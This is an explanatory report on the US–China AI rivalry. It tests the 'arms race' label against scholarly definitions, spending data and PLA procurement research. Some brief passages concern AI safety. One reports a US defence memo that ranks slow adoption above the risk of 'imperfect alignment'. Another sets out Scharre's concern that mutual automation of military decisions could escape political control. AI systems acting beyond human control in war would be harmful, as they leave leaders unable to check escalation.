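# The US–China AI arms race and militarisation, and how to measure technological dominance

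## The claim and the terms it uses

The United States and China are the world's two largest military powers and the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Since the mid-2010s, many officials, company founders and journalists have called their AI rivalry an arms race, likening it to the nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union. They usually argue that AI will decide future wars, so the country that develops it and gets it into its armed forces fastest will be the stronger, whatever weapons the other has. They also argue that the effort to be that country is turning both towards military ends.

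US officials make the claim of an AI arms race most bluntly. In a memorandum of 9 January, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He wrote of an "AI arms race" in which "speed wins", and told the department to treat adoption rates and cycle time (roughly, how quickly it can test and update a system) as "decisive variables". He considers moving too slowly a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not quite do what their users intend. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. Such an advantage would amount to technological dominance, meaning a lead large and lasting enough to decide military outcomes or constrain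 a rival.

Chinese critics use the same picture to accuse the United States. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a think tank, told a conference in Malaysia in September 2026 that Washington was "weaponising and militarising AI" and that China would never let any country dominate the technology, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). Gao is not an official, but the Chinese government has made a related complaint. *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019), a defence white paper from China's State Council Information Office, accused the United States of pursuing "absolute military superiority" through new technology and new institutions.

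A New York Times article from April 2026, which also ran as The Indian Express' *Mutually automated destruction* (2026), describes an escalating global arms race over autonomous weapons, with the United States and China at its centre. Palmer Luckey, founder of the US drone maker Anduril, told the Times that the big powers were building AI arms for "mutually assured destruction", a phrase long used about nuclear weapons. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons, disagreed in the same article. He sees AI as a general-purpose technology, one with uses across the whole economy, and notes that nobody speaks of an electricity arms race. The two countries may also be pursuing different goals. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that industry constraints and Beijing's own policy have led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress.

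### Three claims in one

The popular version bundles together three claims that can be true or false separately.

The capacity claim is about how to measure military strength. It holds that strength now depends less on a country's stockpile, the weapons and munitions it has at a given time, than on its capacity to develop and field AI. Fielding means getting a working system to trained units in useful numbers. The claim is comparative, so stockpiles can still matter, and US officials plainly think they do. In December 2025 the Pentagon's annual report on China still warned of a "large and growing arsenal" (The Washington Times, 2025). Andrew Erickson, who has written a book on China's anti-ship ballistic missiles, drew key points from the report in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (2025). They are largely about hardware, including a planned fleet of nine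 aircraft carriers by 2035 and a missile with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 km. Hegseth's memorandum on cycle times followed seventeen days later.

The race claim is that the United States and China are in an arms race over that capacity. An arms race is a competition in which two rivals build up military power unusually fast, each largely because of the other. Scholars add further criteria and disagree about them. Commercial rivalry between American and Chinese AI companies does not meet that definition, even if it is intense and governments encourage it.

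The militarisation claim is that the AI race, rather than Taiwan, domestic politics or the general advance of technology, is causing the United States and China to militarise.

The race claim and the capacity claim can each be true without the other. Two governments can race hard for an advantage that turns out to be worth little, if each believes the other is about to get it. AI could also transform military power without a race, if each country adopted it at the pace its own engineers and budgets allowed. The militarisation claim is the most demanding of the three, because it requires a race, but a race alone is not enough to make it true.

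### Two senses of militarisation

"Militarisation" can mean putting more AI into weapons, intelligence and command, or it can mean a country devoting a growing share of its money, technology and political attention to military ends. Gao complained about the militarisation of AI, saying that Washington is building it into everything from ballistic missiles to everyday software. The Pentagon's warnings about China's arsenal concern the militarisation of a country, and Erickson's key points from the report do not mention AI.

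Either can happen without the other. An army could put AI into every headquarters while its share of national output shrank, if software took over work that staff officers or costly aircraft used to do. A government could also double its spending on ships and warheads and neglect AI. The technology and the country both become more military when the country's best AI firms and researchers move from civilian to military work. Even so, the military share of AI matters more than the amount, because military use can grow every year and still be a shrinking part of an AI industry that grows faster.

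### What military AI covers

Military AI is AI that armed forces use for any purpose, and most of it is not a weapon. Of the seven flagship projects in Hegseth's memorandum, three are for fighting, two are for intelligence, and two are for the department's general business. GenAI.mil, one of the last two, is meant to give three million civilian and military staff access to commercial AI models.

Analysis software sorts information for people to use. The best-known American case is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 because it was collecting more drone footage, satellite imagery and intercepted signals than people could review. According to The Indian Express, Google helped build software to process the images but withdrew after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over in 2019.

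Decision-support systems go further and propose what to do, as Israel's Gospel does when it recommends targets for air strikes. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) puts Gospel in this class with Ukraine's Delta and the Maven Smart System, a descendant of Project Maven. Maven's inclusion shows how easily a tool for analysis can become one that gives advice. According to the paper, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, wants such systems so much because its leaders see them as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps.

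An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human action once it is activated. Russia's Lancet drone is becoming one. Human pilots steered the early versions to their targets, later versions have autonomous targeting features, and US officials told The New York Times that Russia is building Lancets that circle and pick targets on their own. The Pentagon's rules on such weapons are in Directive 3000.09. In a June memorandum, Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year.

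### Intelligentization and military-civil fusion

The PLA describes its modernisation as three overlapping stages. Mechanization brings in advanced machinery such as ships, tanks and aircraft; informatization connects them through networks, information systems and data; and intelligentization applies AI and other emerging technologies to the whole. In its 2019 white paper, the Chinese government admitted that the PLA had yet to finish mechanization and "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries", and in the same passage put intelligent warfare "on the horizon". It aimed to broadly complete mechanization by 2020, basically complete modernisation by 2035, and have "world-class forces" by mid-century.

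The emphasis has since moved to intelligentization, which *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) describes as a top priority for President Xi Jinping. It gives the PLA's most ambitious long-term goal as matching or exceeding US military capabilities by mid-century. China's five-year plan, adopted in March 2026, prioritises the shift, according to *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare* (Nishanth P, 2026). However, *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) notes that the PLA had published no official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war and that definitions of the term remain "purposefully vague". An outsider can therefore read almost any AI purchase as a step towards intelligentization. The doctrine only partly supports the capacity claim, because intelligentization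 builds on the ships and missiles of the earlier stages rather than replacing them.

The PLA cannot reach this goal with its traditional suppliers alone, so it also relies on military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of joining the civilian and defence economies so that each can use the other's technology. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces it to a 1978 policy of Deng Xiaoping's, which pushed state arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and under Xi the more pressing aim is to bring technology from civilian companies into the military. Beijing also wants more competition in the defence sector, which has long been inefficient.

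To measure how far this has gone, McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two. Close to three-quarters were companies that report no state ownership, and these won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned firms or research institutions. But eleven of the fifteen biggest winners were state-owned firms or defence-linked research institutes. The notices leave out classified work, and McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether the newcomers would have come without the policy. Tang (2026), in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, is more sceptical. The 2026 plan calls for "green channels" to speed civilian technology into the military, and Tang reads the need for such exceptional measures, after so many years of the policy, as a sign that civilian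 firms still struggle to get in.

The Pentagon has no doctrine of that name, but it depends on private firms at least as heavily. Traditionally, a military service writes a specification and a contractor builds to it, largely with public money. With AI, companies usually train models first, using private capital and for commercial customers, and the Pentagon then buys access and adapts them. Trump's June memorandum makes this the general rule. Under it, agencies are to develop AI in-house only where security or the mission rules out a commercial product, and to buy from several vendors. Hegseth wants new models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and wants every AI contract to permit "any lawful use".

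That last demand led to a dispute with Anthropic, a leading US developer. The company refused to supply the military without assurances that its models would not be used for domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, as Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race* reports, drawing on The New York Times. In July 2026 the Air Force ordered contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control systems by 1 September. About a month later it told them there was no immediate need to do so. Meanwhile the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, went on testing the company's Mythos model for cyber operations. Under Trump's memorandum, agencies must make sure that no supplier can switch off or degrade a system on which forces depend, a risk that hardly arises with a shell or warhead the army already owns. Washington also treats the Chinese military's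 dependence on commercial suppliers as a threat. In June 2026 the Pentagon added the technology companies Alibaba and Baidu and the carmaker BYD to its list of firms that support the PLA, Asia Times reported.

### Counting warheads and assessing software

During the Cold War, governments could compare nuclear forces by counting weapons. American and Soviet satellites could photograph missile silos, submarines and bomber bases, and negotiators based treaties on what the photographs showed. In the START treaty of 1991, the two sides assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile and bomber, multiplied it by the number deployed, and limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. This rough count left out warheads in storage, and analysts still argued about accuracy and reliability. But a warhead was a discrete object, expensive to make, that changed little over the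 years and did much the same thing on either side.

An AI model has none of these properties. It is a file of numbers that a computer has derived from data, and copying it costs almost nothing, so a model running on a thousand drones could count as one item or a thousand. Its military value depends on the sensors, data, communications and people around it. Software that finds ships reliably in clear weather may be useless under jamming. Models also age quickly, which is why Hegseth will not let the department rely on ones that are "months or years old". Satellites cannot detect a model either. A Lancet that picks its own target may look just like one that a pilot steers, and a count of airframes would not distinguish them.

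Specialists run into this problem. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the PLA to suppliers but did not count them by technique or military task because the totals could mislead. Bresnick finds it hard to establish where either military stands in AI, let alone compare the two. According to The New York Times, intelligence services fall back on watching their rivals' factory lines, parades and arms deals.

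Some things around the software can still be counted, such as chips, data centres, contracts, drones and trained units. A capacity measure is an estimate, inferred from such evidence, of how fast and how well a country can develop, produce and use new military technology. START's negotiators also inferred warheads from silos, but that inference was much more direct.

### What evidence each claim would need

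A war supports the capacity claim only if the side that invented and adapted faster did better than a count of weapons would have predicted, and did so because of AI rather than cheap drones, foreign aid or favourable terrain. Wars in which an army with superior software ran short of missiles and lost ground would be evidence against the claim. Testing it also requires a usable way to measure capacity for both development and fielding, since a country can be good at one and poor at the other.

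Speeches are weak evidence for the race claim, because officials who want money have an incentive to say they are in a race. Better evidence would be spending and deployment that outpace each country's ordinary modernisation, together with dated decisions that one side made in response to the other's actions. Possible examples of such decisions are American officials' response to the drones that China paraded in Beijing in September 2025 and the PLA's requests to suppliers. Probasco and colleagues found that many of these requests are aimed at countering American strengths at sea and in space. This shows whom the PLA expects to fight, but not that it would buy less if the United States slowed down.

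The militarisation claim holds only if the military share of national resources is rising in both countries and an AI race explains the rise better than the alternatives do. On the action-reaction explanation, each side arms because the other does. On the domestic explanation, each side arms because of its own firms, armed services, politicians and budget habits. On the technological explanation, militaries adopt whatever becomes possible. Only the action-reaction explanation fits the claim, and only if the reaction is to AI in particular. Taiwan gave Chinese leaders a reason to arm long before the current AI boom, and in the 2019 white paper they called "Taiwan independence" forces the gravest immediate threat to peace in the Taiwan Strait. A build-up that began before either military took AI seriously, or that looks the same in countries with no AI rival, would be hard to attribute to an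 AI race.

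## What theory says an arms race is

Scholars disagree about what has to grow in an arms race, how fast, and how much of the growth has to come from the rivalry. The same American and Chinese behaviour can therefore count as an arms race under one definition and ordinary modernisation under another.

### Growth in spending

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed a test for arms races based on military budgets, which Paul Scharre applied to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). The test has four conditions: the military spending of two or more countries grows abnormally fast at the same time, competitive pressure between them rather than domestic politics causes the growth, their foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other, and their capabilities are roughly comparable. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation and growth in an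 arms race at more than 10%, sometimes as much as 20 or 25%. A budget doubles in about sixteen years at 4.5%, seven at 10% and three at 25%.

The threshold excludes ordinary modernisation from the definition, so an army that replaces old equipment is not in an arms race, even if it has a particular rival in mind. Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that other scholars use different thresholds or none, although most require some rapid increase above the normal level.

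He thinks the United States and China arguably meet Wallace's conditions on comparability and interdependence but clearly fail the one on spending. His main evidence is a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon put $5 billion into AI-related research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. The estimate does not show how fast AI spending was growing, but the share is so small that AI could hardly have pushed total budget growth over the 10% threshold. If the rest of the budget had been growing normally, AI spending would have had to rise almost ninefold in a single year to do so. Because the estimate covers only fiscal year 2020, current budgets need a separate test.

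A test based on total spending can also miss a race in one kind of weapon, because rivals may save money on others, so that the total barely changes.

### Numbers and quality

The political scientist Samuel Huntington's *Arms Races* (1958) defines an arms race as a progressive, competitive increase in armaments by two states or coalitions in peacetime, resulting from "conflicting purposes or mutual fears". The definition sets no threshold, but each side must be responding to the other. A government that buys weapons to support industry or reduce unemployment is not racing, and neither is one that believes it needs a certain force whatever its neighbours do. Huntington's example is the US Navy, whose growth in the 1880s and 1890s apparently had nothing to do with any other power. He also rejected the idea of a general arms race among many countries, because either the countries are not responding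 to one another or the general race is the sum of several races between pairs. By this standard, a "global AI arms race" is not a single race, and evidence about Russia or Israel is of little help in judging the US and China.

States can increase their power by building more of the weapons they have or by replacing them with better ones. Huntington thought these lead to very different races. In a quantitative race, each government has to decide how much to take from civilian life for the armed forces, and the side with more resources and determination usually wins. He compared it to a marathon. In a qualitative race, governments have to decide how soon to replace old weapons with new ones. Each new weapon starts a new contest, so the race resembles a series of hundred-yard dashes.

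Huntington found that a qualitative race does not normally raise military budgets, even when the new weapons cost more, because they replace old ones. Costs rose significantly only when states tried to keep both. British naval spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to under £11 million in 1867, while armoured ironclads were replacing wooden battleships. It also fell by 9% between 1903–04 and 1908–09, when Britain introduced the Dreadnought, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. This second fall is a problem for Wallace's test, because it came during the Anglo-German naval race, which Scharre names as a classic case of spiralling spending. British naval spending did climb again before 1914, once both navies were building Dreadnoughts in numbers, but an analyst who waited for the budget to jump would have noticed the race late.

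Huntington also doubted that anyone can keep a lead in quality, such as the "enduring" advantage in AI that the United States wants. A new technology tends to help the weaker side at first, because it devalues the stronger side's existing stock. Britain was far ahead of France in sailing ships, but by 1858 each had 29 steam-powered battleships. In May 1861 France had fifteen ironclads built or under construction and Britain had seven. By 1866 Britain had nineteen and France thirteen. An early lead disappears because scientists who work separately on the same problem tend to solve it at about the same time. By Huntington's reckoning, the Soviet Union exploded an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and a hydrogen bomb only ten months after.

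Part of this argument may not carry over to software. Huntington reasoned that a weapon takes years to go from design to mass production, giving a rival time to learn of it and start its own programme. A developer can copy an AI model in minutes, but armed forces still have to connect it to sensors, test it and train people to use it, so the delay may only have moved from production to deployment.

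He considered qualitative races safer because they burden the public less and tend to leave the two sides equal. If one side stopped innovating and put its resources into building more of the weapons it already had, he would have taken that as a fairly clear sign that it meant to go to war soon. On that view, a sudden rise in a stockpile can indicate a government's intentions, even if the stockpile is a poor measure of the country's strength.

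### Three explanations and what they predict

Barry Buzan, a British scholar of international relations, took the action-reaction and domestic explanations from existing writing on arms races and added the technological explanation in 1987. Shkurti Özdemir (2024) describes all three in *Artificial Intelligence ‘Arms Dynamics’* and applies them to the United States and China.

In the action-reaction explanation, Buzan considers magnitude (how large a state's response to its rival is), timing (how quickly it follows) and awareness (whether the governments know they are responding to each other). If this explanation is right, a state's arms purchases should follow its rival's moves, counter the rival's strengths and slow down when the rival does.

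According to the domestic explanation, military laboratories, arms makers and armed services become permanent organisations with staff and budgets to protect, and politicians use defence orders to manage the economy. If this is right, military spending should follow elections, budget cycles and suppliers' needs, and continue after a threat has faded.

In the technological explanation, civilian and military technology are so closely connected that advances in one are soon used in the other. A government that doesn't adopt new technology will therefore see its weapons go out of date. If this is right, countries at a similar technical level will adopt similar systems at about the same time, whether or not they have a rival.

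Buzan regards the three as complementary. He treats technological change less as a separate cause than as a permanent condition, like the absence of a world government, in which the other two operate. Şahin (2026), in *Algorithmic Bipolarity*, also combines international and domestic causes, arguing that international competition pushes the United States and China towards the same military uses of AI, while domestic institutions determine how each develops them. The United States relies on a network of companies, universities and agencies, and China on central direction.

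The explanations are hard to separate in practice, because domestic institutions assess and report foreign threats. Huntington thought that armed services inevitably overstate the enemy's strength. In 1914 the Germans estimated that the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while the French estimated that the German army had 134,000 more than theirs. In 1956 Congress gave the US Air Force an extra $900 million, partly because of reports of Soviet aircraft production that suited the Air Force and later looked greatly exaggerated.

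### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist, devised the best-known model of action and reaction between the two world wars. Albert Wohlstetter (1974), an American nuclear strategist, described it as putting into equations the views of statesmen such as Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, who blamed the First World War on the growth of armaments. For two identical countries that spend x and y on arms, the model is:

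x′ = ky − ax + g

y′ = kx − ay + g

Here x′ is the rate at which x changes. The term ky means that the more the rival spends, the faster a country raises its own spending, and k measures the strength of this reaction. The term ax slows the increase, because the financial burden grows with the amount spent. The constant g is pressure to arm that does not depend on the rival's spending. Richardson had grievances and ambitions in mind, but g can also represent lobbying by arms makers or the arrival of a new technology.

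Spending settles where x′ and y′ are both zero. For identical countries, this happens at x = y = g/(a − k), provided that the brake is stronger than the reaction. If a = 0.4 and g = 2 for both countries and neither reacts to the other (k = 0), each settles at 2/0.4, or 5. Raising k to 0.2 doubles that level to 2/(0.4 − 0.2), or 10. With k = 0.5, the reaction outweighs the brake and spending grows without limit. If time is measured in years, each country's spending is rising by 4 a year when both spend 20, and by 12 a year when both spend 100.

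Two countries that ignore each other will settle at spending of 5 if g is 2 and at 10 if g is 4, so the level of spending alone does not show whether countries are reacting to each other.

| Reaction (k) | Push from other causes (g) | Where each country's spending settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 10 |
| 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | Nowhere: it grows without limit |

Neither high spending on both sides nor parallel growth therefore shows that two countries are reacting to each other. If both pairs of countries that end at 10 start from 5, spending at first grows by 2 a year in the pair that ignore each other and by 1 a year in the pair that react. A new technology that reached both countries at once could cause parallel growth without any reaction by raising g on both sides.

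The difference appears when one country changes course for reasons of its own. Suppose one cuts its spending from 10 to 5 and keeps it there. The other's spending falls to 7.5 if it reacts with k = 0.2, and stays at 10 if k is zero. Cases this clear are rare, but the best evidence for a reaction is a change on one side with an independent cause, followed by a change on the other.

The model reduces each country's effort to a single sum of money, so it suits quantitative races. A qualitative race between two countries with constant budgets would not show up in it. Wohlstetter criticised theorists who, after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, blamed new technology for endlessly rising budgets. Huntington's naval figures give his criticism some support.

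### The general-purpose-technology objection

Scharre has a more basic objection to the phrase "AI arms race". Drawing on Horowitz and another scholar, Heather Roff, he argues that AI is the wrong kind of thing to have an arms race in. His argument has four premises.

1. An arms race is a competition in arms, and it involves abnormally fast growth in military spending.
2. AI is not a weapon but a general-purpose technology.
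3. Private companies make most of the investment in AI, most of that money does not go into weapons, and the largest long-term gains will probably come from civilian uses.
4. The military part of the spending is far too small to count as abnormal growth.

He concludes that countries may be in a technology race to adopt AI across their economies but are not in an arms race.

The first premise is Wallace's definition, and Huntington would accept only half of it. The second is true, but a general-purpose technology can still be part of an arms race. Steam power was one too, and the naval rivalry of 1840 to 1866, in which Britain and France competed to build steam warships and then ironclads, is the first of the thirteen arms races that Huntington lists. It would be odd to call competition between British and French railways an arms race, but the warships were arms. An autonomous weapon is likewise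 a weapon, whether or not the software inside it counts as one. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) cites a count of at least 30 countries that have air and missile defences with autonomous modes. Scharre himself accepts that armed forces can use AI in weapons.

The third premise is the strongest, because it keeps commercial rivalry out of the definition. It also partly supports the capacity claim. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by only 7% in Russia. Europe's share of world manufacturing rose from about a quarter in 1790 to 62% in 1900, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land. Early adoption of a general-purpose technology, much of it civilian, had made them militarily dominant.

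The fourth premise counts against a race in numbers but not a race in quality, because cheap software could transform a country's weapons while its budget stayed flat. The objection therefore refutes the popular idea that the whole AI competition is an arms race, but not the narrower claim that the United States and China are in a qualitative race in autonomous weapons and AI-based command systems. Without a spending threshold, however, almost any modernisation by two rivals could be called a race, a result Wallace wanted to prevent. Anyone who makes the narrower claim therefore has to show that each side adopts these systems because the other does.

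In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) find it far from clear what "winning" at machine learning, the branch of AI behind most recent progress, would mean, because it is a collection of methods with uses as different as recognising objects in images and composing symphonies. They also expected AI to bring only incremental improvements to existing weapons, drones and battlefield awareness for the foreseeable future. That forecast looks too cautious given systems such as Israel's Gospel, but the question about winning is still a good one. In Huntington's races the challenger usually aimed at parity or superiority, and navies could express either as a ratio of battleships, but neither Washington nor the PLA has a comparable unit for AI.

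Some writers keep the term by widening it. Kot accepts that neither country is spending abnormal sums on AI weapons, but uses "arms race" as a metaphor for competition that grows out of the fear of falling behind. Critics such as Justin Sherman and Jeffrey Ding think the phrase ignores how far AI research crosses borders, and Kot replies that governments increasingly control those exchanges. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, distinguishes conventional races in usable military forces from latent races in enabling resources such as chips, computing power and talent, and from existential races, which governments present as necessary for national or regime survival. It finds elements of all three between the United States and China but classes their competition as mainly latent, the type it associates most closely with paths to war.

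These wider senses describe a real competition, but two countries can compete for chips and engineers without either giving a larger share of its resources to the military. A race in the wide sense is therefore not evidence for the militarisation claim.

### The security dilemma

Scharre thinks "security dilemma" is a better name for the military side of the competition. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes to be safer make another feel less safe. The American political scientist Robert Jervis wrote a classic account of the idea in 1978. A security dilemma requires neither abnormal spending nor hostile intentions. If China put AI into its air defences purely to protect its cities, American pilots would still be less sure of getting past them, and American planners might respond.

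Another political scientist, Charles Glaser, pointed out that a rival's insecurity is not obviously bad, since it may deter an attack. But if the rival responds by arming, the first state may be no safer than before, and both will have spent money on arms. Glaser thinks arming can still be rational in some of these cases, while in others a state would do better with restraint or arms control. So even if Washington and Beijing are in a security dilemma, that alone would not determine whether either should arm.

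Two states can also leave each other worse off without spending much. Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Both armies suffered more as a result, and neither gained a great advantage. Scharre sees a similar danger in speed. Machines react faster than people, so each military may automate more of its decisions to keep up with the other, until political leaders can no longer control how a war escalates. High-frequency trading has contributed to sudden market crashes in much the same way. Regulators can halt trading automatically, but nobody has that authority over two armed forces.

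Rushed testing is another danger. While developing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that can take off like a helicopter, the Pentagon was under pressure to stay on schedule and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Hegseth accepts a similar trade-off when he ranks slowness as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment. Neither danger depends on an arms race in Wallace's sense, so low spending on military AI does not rule them out.

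### When civilian and military uses look alike

Security dilemmas are worse when a government cannot tell whether a rival's preparations are defensive. With dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, the government may not even know whether the preparations are military. Kot calls the ease of telling the two uses apart "dual-use distinguishability" and argues that states compete harder when the uses are difficult to distinguish, because they cannot rely on the other side's peaceful intentions.

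Earlier scholars mostly attributed the ambiguity to the technology itself. Kot adds that it also depends on how far a country's private firms have to serve the state's aims and how closely its civilian and military industries are joined. If firms cannot easily refuse the state, and the armed forces draw heavily on civilian industry, a foreign government has reason to treat any civilian laboratory as a potential military one.

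Kot's evidence is the history of American export controls. From the 1990s, Washington's policy was to approve sales of dual-use goods to civilian users in China and refuse those that would directly and significantly strengthen the PLA. Officials therefore had to tell civilian from military uses, and they grew less confident that they could, especially as Xi involved more of Chinese society in national security work. On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. Officials said their target was the Chinese military, which had used supercomputers to design weapons. Critics saw an attempt to hold back the whole Chinese economy. Kot's theory accounts for both views, because officials who cannot tell military from civilian buyers can stop sales to the military only by stopping sales to civilians too.

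Other explanations fit the same history. Washington may have come to fear China for unrelated reasons, and that fear could have made officials both see more ambiguity and want tighter controls. Or they may have used the ambiguity as a pretext for an economic policy they already favoured. Kot acknowledges that a single case cannot show how widely the theory applies. The theory should also apply to how China sees the United States, because the Pentagon's reliance on commercial models gives Chinese planners good reason to see every leading American AI company as a military supplier. If they do, civilian progress in one country could set off a military build-up in the other, and commercial rivalry could cause an arms race.

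### Buzan's explanations applied to AI

In her book, Shkurti Özdemir examines whether the United States and China are in an AI arms race. She compares their data, computing hardware, talent, research, patents and investment, then applies each of Buzan's explanations to the rivalry. She gives private companies a larger role in the domestic explanation than Buzan did, because he developed his version during the Cold War.

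Buzan doubted the distinction between normal and abnormal arming, because he thought constant technical progress made it normal for states to keep investing in weapons. He proposed a scale instead. At the lowest level, states modernise only to maintain the military status quo. In an arms competition they also adjust to each other's changes, and in an arms race they do so intensely enough to risk war. Shkurti Özdemir places the United States and China in the middle category, arms competition. She finds that outside threats and domestic interests both contribute, but that technology is the main driver. A reviewer in Insight Turkey's *Artificial Intelligence “Arms Dynamics”* summarises her as saying that the two states are driven less by a desire for confrontation than by fear of falling behind technologically.

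Her verdict depends heavily on her definitions. She denies that there is a race because neither state is willing to start a direct war with the other, at least in the short term. This makes the danger of war part of the definition of an arms race. Huntington separated arms races from war so that he could ask when one leads to the other, and several of the thirteen races he studied ended peacefully. Her spending figures are a better argument against a race. By her figures, Chinese defence spending rose by 110% between 2008 and 2022, or 5 to 6% a year, while American spending fell by 14%. Wallace's definition requires abnormal growth on both sides at once, which these figures do not show.

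The priority Shkurti Özdemir gives to technology is harder to test. If technological change is always in the background, as Buzan thought, almost any build-up will seem to fit a technological explanation. Fear of falling behind is also ambiguous evidence, because it can be a reaction to a rival. If American officials would worry less about the pace of AI without China close behind, the action-reaction model explains at least part of their fear. The reviewer in Insight Turkey, where Shkurti Özdemir is an assistant editor, praised the book but wanted more on the limits of applying Cold War models to a technology so embedded in civilian life.

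### Observations that would separate the explanations

The three explanations overlap, but they lead to different expectations in particular circumstances.

- One country slows down for reasons of its own, such as a budget crisis or a failed programme. If action and reaction drive the build-up, the other should ease off after a delay. If domestic interests or technology drive it, the other should carry on.
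- One country reveals a new system. A reaction should appear as a dated decision soon afterwards, in proportion to the threat and aimed at that system. If the programme was already in the budget, or would do little against the new system, another explanation fits better.
- Countries with similar technical skill but no AI rival make their own choices about military AI. If they adopt it as fast as the United States and China do, technology probably explains most of the build-up. If they fall well behind, rivalry probably matters.
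- Domestic politics changes while the foreign threat stays the same. If spending then follows the new leaders, or goes on systems that suppliers want to sell and the armed forces do not want to buy, the domestic explanation gains.
- A civilian company makes an advance with no known military use. On Kot's argument the rival government should respond anyway, and more strongly if it believes that the company cannot refuse its own state.

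## What the two militaries spend and buy

Scharre used an estimate that AI-related research and development took about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget in fiscal year 2020. The Trump administration asked for far more for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, and its requests for drones and AI grew fast enough to look like an arms race. But the Pentagon cannot spend the money until Congress appropriates it, and by 5 December 2026 Congress had not passed a full-year defence budget. China announces a total for defence each year but no figure for AI, so researchers use the notices the PLA posts for suppliers to piece together what it buys.

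### The American request

The administration asked for $1.5 trillion, with $1.15 trillion to come through yearly appropriations and $350 billion through reconciliation, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). Reconciliation is a separate budget procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by simple majority, without the minority-party votes that appropriations normally need.

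The steepest rise was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which the Pentagon set up in 2025 to take over from Replicator, a Biden-era drone programme. The group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* explains that only $1 billion of this was in the regular budget and $53.6 billion was in the reconciliation request. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said reconciliation gave the Pentagon more freedom over when to commit the money and suited one-off increases and fast-changing technology.

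The 240-fold rise exaggerates the change, because the Pentagon was already paying for drones under other headings. It had asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones in fiscal 2026. DefenseScoop puts the comparable request for 2027 at more than $70 billion, a little over four times as much. Hurst also said that the armed services would run many of the programmes themselves, so the group would pass much of its budget on to them.

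Officials and journalists also call the $53.6 billion "Drone Dominance". When the Pentagon launched that programme in December 2025, it planned only to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or roughly $3,000 each. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* breaks down the $53.6 billion as follows.

| Purpose | Request ($ billion) | Share of the programme | Share of the $1.5 trillion |
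|---|---|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 | 32% | 1.1% |
| Defences against drones | 14.4 | 27% | 1.0% |
| Contested logistics (supplying forces under attack) | 13.5 | 25% | 0.9% |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | 8% | 0.3% |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 | 8% | 0.3% |
| Total | 53.6 | 100% | 3.6% |

Collaborative autonomy, which lets groups of unmanned systems work together, is the only budget line clearly about AI, and it makes up a twelfth of the $53.6 billion programme. The other lines may include AI, but a drone that a soldier steers by video needs little of it. Most of the money goes to airframes, supply and defences, so the total is a poor measure of spending on autonomous weapons.

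MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists another $46 billion in the request for government-owned AI infrastructure, also through reconciliation. Hindustan Times' *Trump seeks $1.5 trillion defence budget for 2027* gives a total of $58.5 billion for AI and battlefield command networks. That is 3.9% of the request and more than five times the share in Scharre's estimate for 2020, although that estimate did not cover whole command networks. The $46 billion is probably part of the $58.5 billion. If so, the regular budget included at most $12.5 billion for AI and command networks, about 1% of its total.

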